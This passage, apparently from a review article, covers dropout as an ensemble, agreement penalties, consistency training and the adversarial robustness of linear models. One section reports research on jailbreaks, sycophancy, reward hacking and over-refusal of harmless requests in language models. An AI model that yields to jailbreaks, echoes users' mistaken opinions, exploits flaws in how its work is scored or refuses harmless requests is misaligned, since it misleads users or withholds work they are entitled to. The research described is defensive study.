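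A larger experiment gave a similar but less precise result. Srivastava and colleagues averaged the predictions of k randomly chosen sub-networks of a full-sized MNIST classifier. It took about 50 sub-networks to match the error rate of the scaled network, which needs only one forward pass. With more than 50, the average was slightly better, but by less than one standard deviation.

### 360 networks with separate weights

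Hinton and colleagues described dropout as an extreme form of bagging, in which each model trains on a single example and shares its weights with all the other models. They argued that this sharing regularises the weights much better than the standard method of shrinking them towards zero. Warde-Farley and colleagues tested how much the sharing matters by removing it.

They tried 50 random combinations of training settings and layer sizes for a dropout network on the full ten-digit MNIST task. The network that did best on held-out data had a test error of 1.06%. They then used the same settings to train 360 separate networks. Each had its own random starting weights, its own sample of the training set drawn with replacement, and a single dropout mask that stayed the same during training and testing. These networks had the same kinds of architecture as dropout's sub-networks but did not share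 weights.

Averaging the logits of all 360 networks gave 166 errors on the 10,000 test images, compared with 106 for the single dropout network. Warde-Farley and colleagues concluded that sharing weights has a substantial regularising effect.

They cautioned that they had chosen the training settings for how well they worked with dropout, and that the best settings for separate networks might be different. Tuning 360 networks individually would have taken a great deal of computation. They also noted that 360 networks are a tiny ensemble compared with the number of sub-networks in a dropout network.

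Drawing the training examples with replacement may have been a further handicap. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) point out that such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct training examples, and in their own experiments neural networks did worse with bagging than when every network saw all the data. Each of the 360 networks had also permanently lost a random part of its units. In the Toronto experiments, a single ordinary network with a max-norm limit and no dropout had an error of 1.35%, lower than the 360 networks together. The two groups used different networks, but the comparison suggests that the members of the untied ensemble were weak. The experiment is good evidence that a dropout network does more than approximate an ensemble of separately trained sub-networks with less computation,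 but it does not show that dropout beats an ensemble of full networks trained on all the data.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, studied Monte Carlo dropout, the alternative to weight scaling. They acknowledge that researchers already knew this procedure as model averaging. They contributed a different interpretation, which also uses the spread of the outputs.

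A Bayesian model gives every possible set of weights a probability that depends on how well that set explains the training data. It predicts by averaging over all the sets, weighted by their probabilities, which takes too much computation to do exactly for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani proved that dropout training with an L2 penalty approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. On this view, the masks are samples from an approximate distribution over the weights, and disagreement between passes with different masks is a sign of uncertainty.

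They illustrated this with about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Hawaii. A network with weight scaling confidently predicted an implausible value far beyond the dates in the training data. The same network with Monte Carlo dropout also predicted implausible values, but they varied widely between passes, which indicated that the prediction was unreliable.

Researchers dispute how well dropout approximates Bayesian averaging. Srivastava and colleagues note that dropout weights every sub-network equally, whereas a Bayesian average gives more weight to models that fit the data. They compared the methods on predicting how cells in different tissues splice RNA, using a small data set of 2,932 training examples. An ordinary network scored 440 bits, a dropout network 567 and a Bayesian neural network 623, where higher is better. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues add that any sensible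 approximation to the Bayesian answer has to depend on the training data, but the dropout rate is often fixed in advance. When it is, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues consider it more plausible to regard dropout as an ensemble of networks that share parameters.

### How different the members are

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed a simple alternative to Monte Carlo dropout, the deep ensemble, which averages the predicted probabilities of independently trained, full-sized networks. They recommend using five, each starting from different random weights and seeing the whole training set in a different order. In their tests, the ensemble's uncertainty estimates matched or significantly outperformed those of Monte Carlo dropout.

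Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) offered an explanation in *Deep Ensembles*. They drew many samples from a trained image classifier by applying dropout with randomly chosen retention probabilities, then compared the samples' predictions with those of networks trained from other random starting weights. On a two-dimensional map of the predictions, the dropout samples stayed close to the original network, while each separately trained network was somewhere else.

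They also plotted accuracy against diversity. They measured diversity as the share of test images that a network labelled differently from the original, divided by that network's error rate, since a less accurate network disagrees more simply by making more mistakes. Separately trained networks differed from the original while remaining about as accurate, whereas dropout samples gained diversity mainly by losing accuracy. The advantage of separate training was larger on harder tasks and with more powerful networks.

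Separately trained networks usually settle in different "basins", which are regions of weight settings with low loss. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) notes that researchers commonly attribute the success of deep ensembles to this. The sub-networks of a dropout network, by contrast, all come from a single set of weights.

### Recent measurements

Two studies compared dropout passes with separate networks on image classification. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) used four of each, and *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner, 2026) used five of each.

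| Data set | Study | Accuracy, Monte Carlo dropout | Accuracy, independent ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Zamyatin and colleagues | 93.6% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sarhangzadeh and colleagues | 93.54% | 94.94% |
| MiniImageNet (photographs) | Sarhangzadeh and colleagues | 64.70% | 70.50% |
| PathMNIST (tissue samples) | Sarhangzadeh and colleagues | 94.14% | 95.01% |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | Sarhangzadeh and colleagues | 98.42% | 98.45% |

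The independent ensemble was more accurate in every row, although the difference on blood cells was negligible. It also required four to five times as much training.

Zamyatin and colleagues' single network was 94.1% accurate, slightly better than the average of four dropout passes. Predictions also varied less across the passes than across the separate networks, scoring 0.022 against 0.037 on a measure that is zero when all members give identical probabilities. Dropout did make the probabilities more trustworthy, narrowing the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.034 for the single network to 0.021, though the ensemble narrowed it to 0.007. These results probably understate what dropout can do, because the group used it only for prediction, at a rate of 0.1, so the network had never learned to work with missing units.

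Sarhangzadeh and colleagues also tested Masksembles, a method between Monte Carlo dropout and an independent ensemble. It uses a few fixed, partly overlapping masks on one shared set of weights, instead of drawing new masks each time. With five masks, its accuracy was 94.61% on CIFAR-10 and 66.24% on MiniImageNet, in both cases between the accuracies of the other two methods.

Separate training does not always give better uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compared separately trained networks with a dropout network at predicting the outcome of simulated car-bumper crashes. Nine of the ten separately trained networks had errors of about 2.5%, roughly half that of the dropout network, but the ensemble was severely overconfident because the range of its predictions was too narrow. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026)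 studied diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In that study, Monte Carlo dropout did no better than deep ensembles and often did worse, and making the separately trained networks more diverse did not improve the ensemble.

### In what sense dropout is an ensemble

Dropout makes predictions as an ensemble does. For a single layer, the scaled network's prediction is exactly the renormalised geometric mean of its sub-networks' predictions. In the deeper networks that researchers have tested, it is close to their average.

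Dropout training differs from training an independent ensemble because it rewards agreement among the sub-networks. For a single linear unit and squared error, Baldi and Sadowski showed that the expected dropout loss equals the loss of the average prediction plus a penalty equal to the variance of the sub-networks' predictions, Σ_i w_i² x_i² p(1 − p), where x_i is the ith input and w_i its weight.

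In practice, a dropout network behaves more like one good member of an ensemble than like a whole ensemble. Srivastava and colleagues report that in the 2012 ImageNet competition, a single convolutional network trained with dropout had an error of 40.7% on the validation images, and averaging five such networks reduced it to 38.1%. Averaging should have helped much less if each network had already captured the full benefit of a large, varied ensemble.

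Much of dropout's benefit therefore seems to come from how shared weights constrain training, and less from averaging different predictions. Warde-Farley and colleagues did not determine how much each contributes, but they used a variant called dropout boosting to test whether the random noise alone could explain the gain.

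## Two tests of whether resistance to noise explains the gain

A network trained with dropout may do better on new data simply because it becomes insensitive to its own internal noise, with averaging over sub-networks contributing little. Warde-Farley and colleagues tested this explanation in 2013 and rejected it, but Bachman and colleagues defended it after their own test in 2014.

### Dropout boosting

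Boosting builds an ensemble by training each new model to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Only the combined prediction has to be good, so individual models may be poor. Warde-Farley and colleagues applied this principle to dropout's sub-networks.

For a training example with input v and correct answer y, ordinary dropout maximises the average log probability that the sub-networks give to the correct answer:

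(1/N) Σ_μ log p(y | v; μ),

where N is the number of possible masks μ. Dropout boosting instead maximises

log p_ens(y | v),

where p_ens is the renormalised geometric mean of all N predictions. Both methods draw the same masks with the same probabilities, and both update only the weights of the sampled child at each step.

Dropout and boosting differ in the error that drives the update. With a softmax output, a training step moves each of the child's logits in proportion to a target (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others) minus a predicted probability. Dropout uses the child's own probability, while boosting uses the ensemble's. Suppose a child gives the correct class a probability of 0.3 and the ensemble gives it 0.9. Dropout pushes the child's logit for that class up in proportion to 0.7, and boosting in proportion to only 0.1, because the ensemble is already nearly right. Computing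 the ensemble's prediction exactly would mean running every sub-network, so the group used the scaled network's prediction instead.

Warde-Farley and colleagues reasoned that if learned resistance to noise explained dropout's gain, boosting should do about as well as dropout, because it uses the same noise. If dropout instead worked more like bagging, boosting should do worse, because it fits one very large ensemble of strong models to the training data and may overfit. They also required boosting to do at least as well as ordinary training, since poor results from a method that cannot train at all would not distinguish the two explanations.

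For each of the 50 random combinations of settings from their earlier search on the ten-digit MNIST task, they trained one network with dropout, one with dropout boosting and one with neither. Dropout was consistently better than ordinary training. Dropout boosting was on average little better than ordinary training, and the difference was not significant (Wilcoxon signed-rank test, p > 0.7). They concluded that masking noise alone does not produce dropout's benefits.

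A few of the boosted networks came close to very good results, so a search designed for boosting might have found better settings. But across the same 50 combinations, boosting showed no advantage comparable to dropout's.

### A penalty on disagreement

Bachman and colleagues separated the noise from the labels. In their method, pseudo-ensemble agreement, the parent model learns from the labels with all its units present. The noise enters only through a penalty on children whose predictions differ from the parent's. In its simplest form, the objective for one example is

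L( f(x), y ) + E[ KL( P(x) ‖ P(x; ξ) ) ],

where P(x) is the parent's predicted distribution over the classes, P(x; ξ) is the child's, and E is an average over the noise. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_c P(c) log( P(c)/Q(c) ), is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If the parent gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a child with 0.9 and 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.04, and a child with 0.5 and 0.5 incurs 0.19. The general method can also penalise disagreement in the hidden layers, with a separate weight for each layer.

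For a softmax output, this objective can be identical to dropout's. Let f_c be the parent's logit for class c, f_c(ξ) the child's, and A(f) = log Σ_k exp(f_k), so the log probability of class c is f_c − A(f). We assume the noise leaves the average logits unchanged, E[f_c(ξ)] = f_c.

1. A child's loss on the correct class y is A(f(ξ)) − f_y(ξ).
2. Averaged over the noise, this becomes E[A(f(ξ))] − f_y, by the assumption.
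3. The parent's own loss is A(f) − f_y. Dropout's expected loss is therefore the parent's loss plus R = E[A(f(ξ))] − A(f). Wager, Wang and Liang had already derived this term in 2013 as the regulariser that dropout adds to logistic regression.
4. The KL divergence from parent to child is Σ_c P(c)(f_c − f_c(ξ)) + A(f(ξ)) − A(f).
5. Averaged over the noise, the sum in step 4 vanishes, again by the assumption, and what remains is R.

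The earlier example of four children with logits of 3, 2, 1 and 0 confirms this. The average KL divergence from parent to child is 0.094, which equals the gap between the children's average loss (0.295) and the parent's (0.201).

The assumption holds for a single softmax layer with weight scaling, but only approximately for a deep network. If g_c is the gap between the parent's logit for class c and the children's average, the two objectives differ by g_y − Σ_c P(c) g_c. The difference is zero when the gap is the same for every class, and small when the parent gives the correct class y a probability close to 1.

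### What the penalty achieved

Bachman and colleagues compared the two objectives on MNIST, using networks with two hidden layers of 800 rectified units. Networks trained with dropout had an average error of 1.05% over five random starting points, and those trained with the agreement penalty had an average error of 1.08%, a difference of three images in 10,000. They don't report the error of the same network trained without noise, but Srivastava and colleagues' larger network, trained with a max-norm limit and no dropout, had an error of 1.35%.

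Because no child model was trained on labels, Bachman and colleagues concluded that resistance to noise plays more than the minor role that Warde-Farley and colleagues had given it. They also took the result as support for the co-adaptation account, because the penalty is low only if the prediction changes little whichever units are dropped.

The penalty does not need labels, so it can also use unlabelled images. Bachman and colleagues labelled only a few of the 60,000 MNIST training images, trained on those with dropout, and applied the penalty to the rest. Some of the networks first learned to reconstruct images from damaged copies (pretraining). The test errors were:

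| Labelled images | Dropout | Agreement penalty | Dropout, pretrained | Agreement penalty, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.89% | 10.79% | 13.54% | 5.21% |
| 600 | 7.59% | 2.44% | 5.68% | 2.87% |
| 1,000 | 5.80% | 2.23% | 4.71% | 2.64% |
| 3,000 | 3.60% | 1.91% | 3.00% | 2.30% |

The dropout networks without pretraining were trained without the unlabelled images, so much of the gap in the first two columns may come from the extra data. The pretrained dropout networks did use those images, but they still had higher errors than networks that used the penalty without pretraining. With 100 labels, the penalty also included a term that rewards confident predictions, so it encouraged more than resistance to noise.

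In a second experiment, Bachman and colleagues had only 120 labelled photographs, in ten classes, for the target task. They first trained a convolutional network on the 50,000 labelled images of CIFAR-100, which cover 100 other classes, then replaced its upper layers and trained the new ones on the 120 photographs. Accuracy was 55.5% with dropout and 57.4% with the penalty added on the CIFAR-100 images and other unlabelled photographs. The best previous published result was 48.6%, but they attribute most of the improvement over it to dropout and to pretraining with labels.

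They also improved a classifier that labels film-review sentences as positive or negative, using noise during training but no agreement penalty. Accuracy rose from 83.4% to 85.3% when they added random numbers to the weights, to 87.8% when they used a random half of the model's internal dimensions for each sentence, and to 88.9% when they did both. The random-half method also averaged 50 random child models at prediction time, so part of its gain may come from ordinary model averaging.

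### The reviewers' objections

The conference published the reviews of an earlier draft and the replies to them. One reviewer wrote that the penalty had little connection to the general framework presented before it and lacked a theoretical motivation, and asked whether it matched the known regulariser for linear models. Bachman and colleagues replied that they had a derivation, which they added to the final paper. The derivation settles the reviewer's question for a single softmax layer, but not for the hidden-layer penalties or the other measures of disagreement used in the few-label experiments.

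Another reviewer asked whether the comparison was fair to dropout, which might have done better with a smaller network or a higher dropout rate when labels were scarce. Bachman and colleagues answered that they chose the architecture and training settings using standard dropout, and tuned only the staged training for the penalty. This answers the concern that they tuned the baseline less, but they did not say whether those settings were the best for dropout at each number of labels. They also acknowledged that an update with the penalty takes about twice as much computation as a dropout update.

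A third reviewer objected that similar accuracy does not show that both methods work by discouraging co-adaptation. The reply was that a formal measure of dependence between units would be desirable but was beyond the scope of the paper. The derivation shows why the two methods should give similar errors, but the objection still stands because the experiment did not measure what the units in either network had learned.

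### Why both results can be right

An identity from the theory of ensembles connects the two experiments. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, set it out for ensembles that average their members' logits. The members' average loss equals the loss of the combined prediction plus the average KL divergence from the combined prediction to each member. For dropout, this means that

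average loss of the children = loss of p_ens + average of KL( p_ens ‖ p_μ ),

where p_μ is the prediction of the child with mask μ. Dropout minimises the whole right-hand side and boosting only its first term. The agreement penalty restores the second term, with the parent standing in for the ensemble.

| Method | Lowers the loss of the combined or parent prediction | Penalises each child's deviation | Result on MNIST |
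|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | yes | no | baseline |
| Dropout boosting | yes | no | about the same as ordinary training |
| Dropout | yes | yes | clearly better than ordinary training |
| Agreement penalty | yes | yes | about the same as dropout |

With a single softmax layer, p_ens is exactly the scaled parent's prediction, so boosting has the same objective as ordinary training, and the masks only determine which weights each step updates. The match is approximate in deeper networks, but it still makes boosting's poor results unsurprising.

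Boosting therefore exposes a network to noise without rewarding resistance to it. Suppose two children have logits of 5 and −1 for the correct class, against 0 for the only other class. Their average logit is 2, which gives a loss of 0.127 under boosting, however far apart the two logits are. Under dropout their average loss is 0.660, and it would fall to 0.127 if both children had a logit of 2. Warde-Farley and colleagues showed that noise alone is not enough, but they did not measure whether the boosted networks were any less sensitive to their masks than ordinary ones, so their result leaves open whether resistance to noise helps.

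Their result may also reflect a general difficulty with training an ensemble on its combined loss. Jeffares and colleagues trained ensembles of separate networks on ImageNet, either training each network independently or training them all jointly to minimise the ensemble's loss. Independent training did better with all eight architectures. An ensemble of five ResNet-18 networks, for example, reached 68.10% accuracy with independent training and 62.74% with joint training.

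Jeffares and colleagues call the cause learner collusion. If the right answer is 10, two networks that predict 8 and 12 have the same average as two that both predict 10, and joint training does not prevent them from drifting apart in this way. In tests on numerical predictions, subtracting each network's constant bias typically removed about half of the disagreement in jointly trained ensembles. Leaving out a few members at random also raised the error sharply. A jointly trained network is useful mainly alongside its partners, which resembles co-adaptation between whole networks.

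From their general theory, Wood and colleagues draw the related conclusion that disagreement between an ensemble's members should be traded off against their individual accuracy rather than simply maximised.

Because of the identity, these experiments also cannot show whether the gain comes from resistance to noise or from training many good models. Requiring every child to be right amounts to requiring the combined prediction to be right and every child to stay close to it, so under these conditions the two explanations describe the same objective.

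If the penalty explains the gain from dropout, random masks should be unnecessary. *Explicit Dropout* (Agrawal, Oleksiienko and Iosifidis, 2026) tested this in transformers by adding a fixed penalty to the loss, equal to the squared difference between a layer's outputs with and without masks, averaged over the masks. In a seven-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, random dropout in the feed-forward layers gave an accuracy of 85.14%, and the fixed penalty in the same layers gave 86.14%. Adding the penalty to other parts of the network gave between 83.92% and 86.38%.

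This is weaker support for the agreement account than it seems. Agrawal and colleagues approximate the average over masks, which reduces the penalty on the layer's "values" (one of the quantities a transformer computes from each input) to (1 − p)²/2 times the sum of the squared values. That penalty limits the size of the values but does not measure how much the children disagree.

The agreement penalty also cannot explain a gain in the very large residual networks that Maass and Chizat studied, because their child models hardly differ from the parent.

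Warde-Farley's group and Bachman's both studied noise on a network's units and tested on clean data, so neither measured accuracy on corrupted or attacked inputs. Bachman's group also added random noise to the pixels when training with few labels, but reported errors only on ordinary test images.

### Consistency training

Later researchers developed the agreement penalty into a family of methods called consistency training. Laine and Aila (2016) introduced the Π-model in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*. It runs each image through the network twice, each time with a different dropout mask, different random noise and a slight shift or flip. The loss combines the usual classification loss on labelled images with the squared difference between the two predictions on all images.

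With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, the Π-model reduced the error to 12.36%, from 34.85% when training on the labelled images alone. With all 50,000 labels, it reduced the error only from 6.05% to 5.56%. A variant compares each prediction with a running average of the network's earlier predictions, so it needs only one run per image. Its error with 4,000 labels was 12.16%.

Laine and Aila raised the weight of the agreement term slowly from zero over the first 80 passes through the data. When they raised it faster, the network often settled into a solution that did not classify the images meaningfully. Two predictions agree perfectly if the network gives the same answer to every image, so agreement is useful only after the network has learned from the labels to tell some of the classes apart.

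#### The most damaging mask

Park, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Dropout for Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning*, replaced one of the two random masks with a harmful one. Their method works as follows:

1. It draws an ordinary random mask.
2. It estimates, from the gradient, how much switching each unit on or off would increase the divergence between the network's output and a target, which is either the correct label or the output under the random mask.
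3. It changes the most damaging entries first, and stops when the mask has moved a set distance from the random one. Without this limit, the method could switch off a whole layer.
4. It trains the network to keep the divergence small under the new mask.

On MNIST with all labels, the error was 0.53% with dropout, 0.50% with the Π-model and 0.46% with adversarial dropout. With 1,000 labels, adversarial dropout and the Π-model had nearly the same error, at 0.99% and 1.00%. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, combining adversarial dropout with a similar worst-case change to the input gave an error of 9.22%.

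This brings dropout closer to robust optimisation, but the adversary here chooses which units to remove, whereas an attacker usually changes the input. Park and colleagues tested only on clean images, so their results concern generalisation, not robustness, despite the method's name.

#### R-Drop

*R-Drop* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to transformers. It runs each example through two child models, trains both on the correct answer, and adds to the loss the KL divergence between their predictions, averaged over both directions and multiplied by a weight α. Ordinary dropout already contains a disagreement penalty, so R-Drop in effect strengthens it.

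The stronger penalty helped on every task the group tried. Across eight small translation tasks, the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 32.44 to 34.68. On eight language-understanding tasks, the average score of a fine-tuned BERT model rose from 82.85 to 84.06. On ImageNet, a fine-tuned vision transformer improved from 83.97% to 84.38%.

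The best strength depended on the task. In German-to-English translation, the BLEU score was 34.64 without the penalty, 36.05 with α = 1, 37.25 with α = 5 and 36.95 with α = 10. Comparing three children instead of two made almost no difference (37.30).

R-Drop was less successful in *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026), which describes a model that finds private information in text. R-Drop improved an intermediate version by 0.6 points on a seven-language test, but it lowered a later version's score by 0.5 points on documents in twenty languages, and the developers left it out.

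R-Drop also needs dropout, which is often turned off in large language models. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) turns it back on, using the masks as a repeatable source of random variation during training rather than to improve generalisation.

#### Changed prompts in place of changed networks

Consistency training for language models now often varies the prompt instead of the network. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer a request wrapped in misleading text as it had originally answered the plain request. The wrapping was either a jailbreak, which is text designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse, or a user's mistaken opinion, which models tend to echo (sycophancy).

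On Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, this reduced the success rate of jailbreaks on one test set from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that look harmful. A variant that matches the model's internal activations instead of its words answered more of these harmless requests but stopped fewer attacks. Averaged over two test sets for each measure, it answered 88.3% of the harmless requests and let through 38.1% of attacks, while the version that matches words answered 75.5% and let through 5.7%.

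Unlike the dropout experiments, this one tested hostile inputs. Some of the jailbreaks were new to the model, but the group did not report an attack designed against the retrained model.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes such methods with one general formula, E[ d( f(x, τ₁), f(x, τ₂) ) ], where τ₁ and τ₂ are two perturbations of the same input x, f is the quantity that should stay the same, and d measures how much f differs between them. The formula also covers the Π-model's agreement term if the perturbations include dropout masks.

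Their results depended heavily on the choice of f. Some models produce text that resembles distress after users repeatedly reject their answers. Matching the model's words almost eliminated this behaviour, while all three methods that matched internal states made it worse.

As with the Π-model, training for agreement helps only if the behaviour it spreads is good. Irpan and colleagues warn that the method could make a model consistently unsafe, and they trained only on requests that the model had refused when they were stated plainly. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that consistency training reliably reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but increased sycophancy. The increase was strongest in models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions and nearly absent in those that had. The paper's explanation is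 that sycophancy was already consistent, whereas reward hacking varied more: when two models of different sizes labelled the same prompts, their labels diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

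## Random and worst-case changes to the input of a linear model

The experiments with dropout boosting and the agreement penalty tested resistance to noise inside a network. In a model with no hidden layers, dropout perturbs the input instead. The model's output is a score, Σ_j w_j x_j, where w_j is the weight on input x_j, and simple algebra shows which kinds of input perturbation dropout training guards against.

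### The penalty in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number y with the score and uses squared error as the loss. If dropout divides the kept inputs by p, the noisy input x̃_j is x_j/p with probability p and 0 otherwise.

1. The average of x̃_j is x_j, and its variance is x_j²/p − x_j², or x_j²(1 − p)/p.
2. The masks are independent, so the noisy score has the mean Σ_j w_j x_j and the variance ((1 − p)/p) Σ_j w_j² x_j².
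3. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, the expected squared error is that of the average prediction plus the variance. For one example this gives (y − Σ_j w_j x_j)² + ((1 − p)/p) Σ_j w_j² x_j².
4. Over the whole training set, dropout therefore adds the penalty

((1 − p)/p) Σ_j w_j² ‖X_j‖²,

where X_j is the column of values that input j takes across the training examples and ‖X_j‖² is the sum of their squares.

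This is the variance that Baldi and Sadowski found for a linear unit, rewritten for the convention that divides by p. For the three-input unit with activations 3, 1 and 2 and weights 2, 2 and −2, the penalty at p = 0.5 is 36 + 4 + 16 = 56, which equals the variance of the eight totals under that convention.

Unlike an ordinary L2 penalty, the dropout penalty includes the factor ‖X_j‖², so it does not depend on the units of the inputs. Recording a length in centimetres instead of metres makes the input 100 times larger and the weight 100 times smaller, which leaves the penalty unchanged. The penalty also grows in proportion to the size of the training set, so more data does not remove its effect. If the model has only one input, the best weight under dropout is p times the best weight without it, however many examples there are.

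An input that is zero in every training example, such as a corner pixel in MNIST, has ‖X_j‖² = 0, so dropout does not penalise its weight. Dropout multiplies an input by 0 or 1/p, which leaves a black pixel black, but an attacker can easily turn that pixel grey.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability q that the example belongs to the class labelled 1. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, studied a family of models that includes both kinds of regression. Across this family, dropout on the inputs adds a penalty that does not depend on the labels, the same term that the agreement penalty reproduces for a softmax layer. They approximated it as half the variance of the noisy score times the curvature of the loss. For logistic regression the curvature is q(1 − q), which gives

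((1 − p)/2p) Σ_i q_i(1 − q_i) Σ_j x_ij² w_j²,

where i runs over the training examples. The approximation is close in the earlier example of four children with logits 3, 2, 1 and 0. The variance of the logits is 1.25 and the parent's probability is 0.818, so the formula gives 0.093, and the exact penalty is 0.094. Wager and colleagues found that the formula is generally accurate but tends to be too high when q is near 0.5 and too low for very confident predictions.

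The factor q(1 − q) makes the penalty adapt to the data. It is 0.25 when q = 0.5 and about 0.01 when q = 0.99, so the same weight and input value add about 25 times as much penalty in the first case as in the second. A weight adds no penalty on an example where its input is zero. A rare input can therefore have a large weight with little penalty if the model makes confident predictions whenever that input is present. An ordinary L2 penalty on a large weight is the same whether the input is rare or common.

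Wager and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 50 useful inputs, each active in 4% of examples, and 1,000 useless inputs that were always active. With 75 training examples, accuracy on test examples that contained a useful input was 73% with dropout and 66% with an L2 penalty. Accuracy on all test examples was 55% with dropout and 53% with the L2 penalty, because most examples contained little or no signal. They add that dropout favours rare and useful inputs only when these work together with other inputs to produce confident predictions, an effect they describe as positive co-adaptation. This is another case in which dropout encourages a dependence that the Toronto group expected it to discourage.

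Large weights on rare inputs help generalisation in tasks such as classifying documents by the words they contain, but they can also let someone fool the classifier by inserting a rare word. Dropout doesn't simulate this attack because it only removes words from the training documents and never adds them.

### One useful feature, copied n times

Suppose that n inputs are identical copies of one useful feature, and that the correct answer equals that feature. Any weights that add up to 1 predict it perfectly, whether they put 1 on a single copy and 0 on the rest or 1/n on every copy. The ordinary training loss is the same for all these solutions, but the dropout penalty is proportional to Σ_j w_j², which is 1 for the single copy and n × (1/n)² = 1/n for the even spread. The even spread has the smallest penalty of all the perfect solutions.

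The benefit of spreading depends on what happens to the input. In this table every copy starts at 1, and the entries are the largest possible change in the score:

| Change to the input | Weight on one copy | Weight spread over n copies | Spread, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy deleted | 1 | 1/n | 0.01 |
| Any change with l2 size up to 1 | 1 | 1/√n | 0.1 |
| Any change with l-infinity size up to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

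Under an l2 limit of ε, an attacker can shift the output by at most ε times the square root of Σ_j w_j², by changing the inputs in proportion to their weights. Under an l-infinity limit of ε, the attacker can change every input by ε, so the largest shift is ε times Σ_j |w_j|. If the weight is spread evenly over n copies of an input, each with weight 1/n, a limit of 1 allows a shift of 1/√n under l2 and 1 under l-infinity. The l-infinity shift is the same as for a single copy. Dropout lowers the sum of squares here but doesn't change the sum of absolute values.

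Dropout can raise the sum of the absolute weights, which is the model's l-infinity sensitivity. Suppose the correct answer is 1, one input has the value 1, and four weaker inputs that carry the same information have the value 0.5. Putting all the weight on the strong input gives a sensitivity of 1. The dropout penalty depends on the squared contributions w_j x_j, so among the solutions that give the correct answer, the penalty is lowest when each input contributes 0.2. The strong input then has a weight of 0.2 and each weak input a weight of 0.4, which raises the sensitivity to 1.8. An attacker who can change every input by 0.1 can therefore shift the score by 0.18 instead of 0.1.

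### Random noise and chosen noise

The same sums explain why a model can tolerate random noise and still fail against an attacker. For example, a linear model might take the 784 pixels of an MNIST image as inputs, with weights of 0.01 or −0.01. If each input can change by 0.1, an attacker who knows the weights raises the inputs with positive weights and lowers the others. Each change adds 0.001 to the score, for a total of 784 × 0.001 = 0.784.

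If the signs of the changes are random, their effects on the score mostly cancel. The shift in the score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √784 × 0.001 = 0.028, which is 1/28 of the attacker's shift. A random change matches the attacker's only if all 784 signs agree, which has a probability of 1 in 2^784. Fewer than one random draw in a million shifts the score by 0.14 or more in a given direction.

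The ratio between the two is the square root of the number of inputs. A 224 × 224-pixel colour photograph has 150,528 inputs, so the attacker's change has 388 times the effect of random signs.

Dropout noise is much larger than the attacker's limit of 0.1 per pixel, but it is still random. If every input is 1 and p = 0.5, dropout changes each input to 0 or 2, a change ten times the attacker's. The score then has a standard deviation of only 0.28. The attacker shifts the score by 2.8 times that standard deviation on every image.

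Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks are vulnerable to such attacks mainly because they behave too much like linear models. Researchers had previously attributed the vulnerability to nonlinearity and overfitting. If overfitting were the cause, dropout would be a natural remedy. But dropout reduces overfitting in a linear model by changing the weights, which leaves the model exactly as linear as before.

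### Penalties as protection against an adversary

Robust optimisation trains a model to minimise the worst loss that an adversary can cause, where the adversary knows the weights and chooses a change to the input from a permitted set. For several linear models, the adversary's problem has an exact solution, which gives a familiar regularisation penalty. The amount of protection depends on which changes the set includes.

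#### Shifting each feature: the lasso

The lasso is linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to set many weights to exactly zero. *Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) relates it to linear regression with an adversary who can add any vector to each column X_j of the training data, as long as the vector's l2 norm is at most c_j. The adversary can reach the limit on every column at once.

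The training loss in their version is ‖y − Xw‖, the l2 size of the prediction errors over all the examples. Shifting column j by c_j can increase it by at most c_j|w_j|. The adversary reaches this maximum for every column at once by moving each one so that all the existing errors grow in proportion. The worst case is therefore exactly

‖y − Xw‖ + Σ_j c_j |w_j|.

Suppose two examples have errors of 3 and 4, so that the loss is 5, and a single feature has a weight of 2 and a limit of 0.5. The adversary changes the feature by −0.3 in one example and −0.4 in the other. The errors become 3.6 and 4.8, and the loss rises to 6, which is 5 + 0.5 × 2. Minimising this worst-case loss is equivalent to the usual lasso, which squares the errors, after a change in the strength of the penalty. The result is still standard in textbooks such as *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026).

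With N training examples, setting every c_j to ε√N lets the adversary change every entry in the data by ε. The lasso can therefore limit the damage from l-infinity changes, which dropout does not. But its penalty is the same whether the model uses one copy of a duplicated feature or spreads the weight evenly across the copies, since the absolute weights add up to 1 in both cases. A model that relies on a single copy fails completely if that copy goes missing.

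#### Shifting the training points: support vector machines

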